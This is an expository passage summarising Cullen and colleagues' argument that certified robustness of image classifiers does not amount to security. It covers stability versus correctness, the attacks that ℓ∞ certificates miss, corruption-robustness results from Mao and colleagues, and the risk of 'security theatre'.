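Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, mainly because a certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer is certifiable everywhere. Benchmarks count a certificate only if the answer matches the known label, but in use nobody knows the label, and a wrong answer can have a valid certificate.

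An adversarial example can therefore have a certificate too. This is less serious if the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. If the altered image is certified at radius ε, the original lies inside the certified box and gets the same answer, so the attack did not change the answer. A certified adversarial example that did change the answer must differ from the original by more than ε in at least one pixel. The objection is strongest where no such limit on the attacker is credible.

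Real attackers can also rotate or shift the image, use a different norm, plant a backdoor during training or steal the model, and an ℓ∞ certificate covers none of these. Certified training has mixed effects on robustness outside the ℓ∞ box. When Mao and colleagues tested certified MNIST networks on 15 kinds of image corruption, certified training greatly improved robustness to some, markedly reduced it for others, and failed on changes in brightness. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker by showing where adversarial examples cannot be, which narrows the search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

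Cullen and colleagues also consider two replies. One is that any proven improvement makes a model safer, even if the protection is incomplete. They accept this but expect the word "guarantee" to encourage users to neglect other defences, so that certificates produce "security theatre". The other is that the methods are still research tools for specialists, who understand the limits. Cullen and colleagues respond that non-specialists will eventually rely on these systems, so researchers should already explain which attacks a certificate covers, at what radius and for what kind of data.
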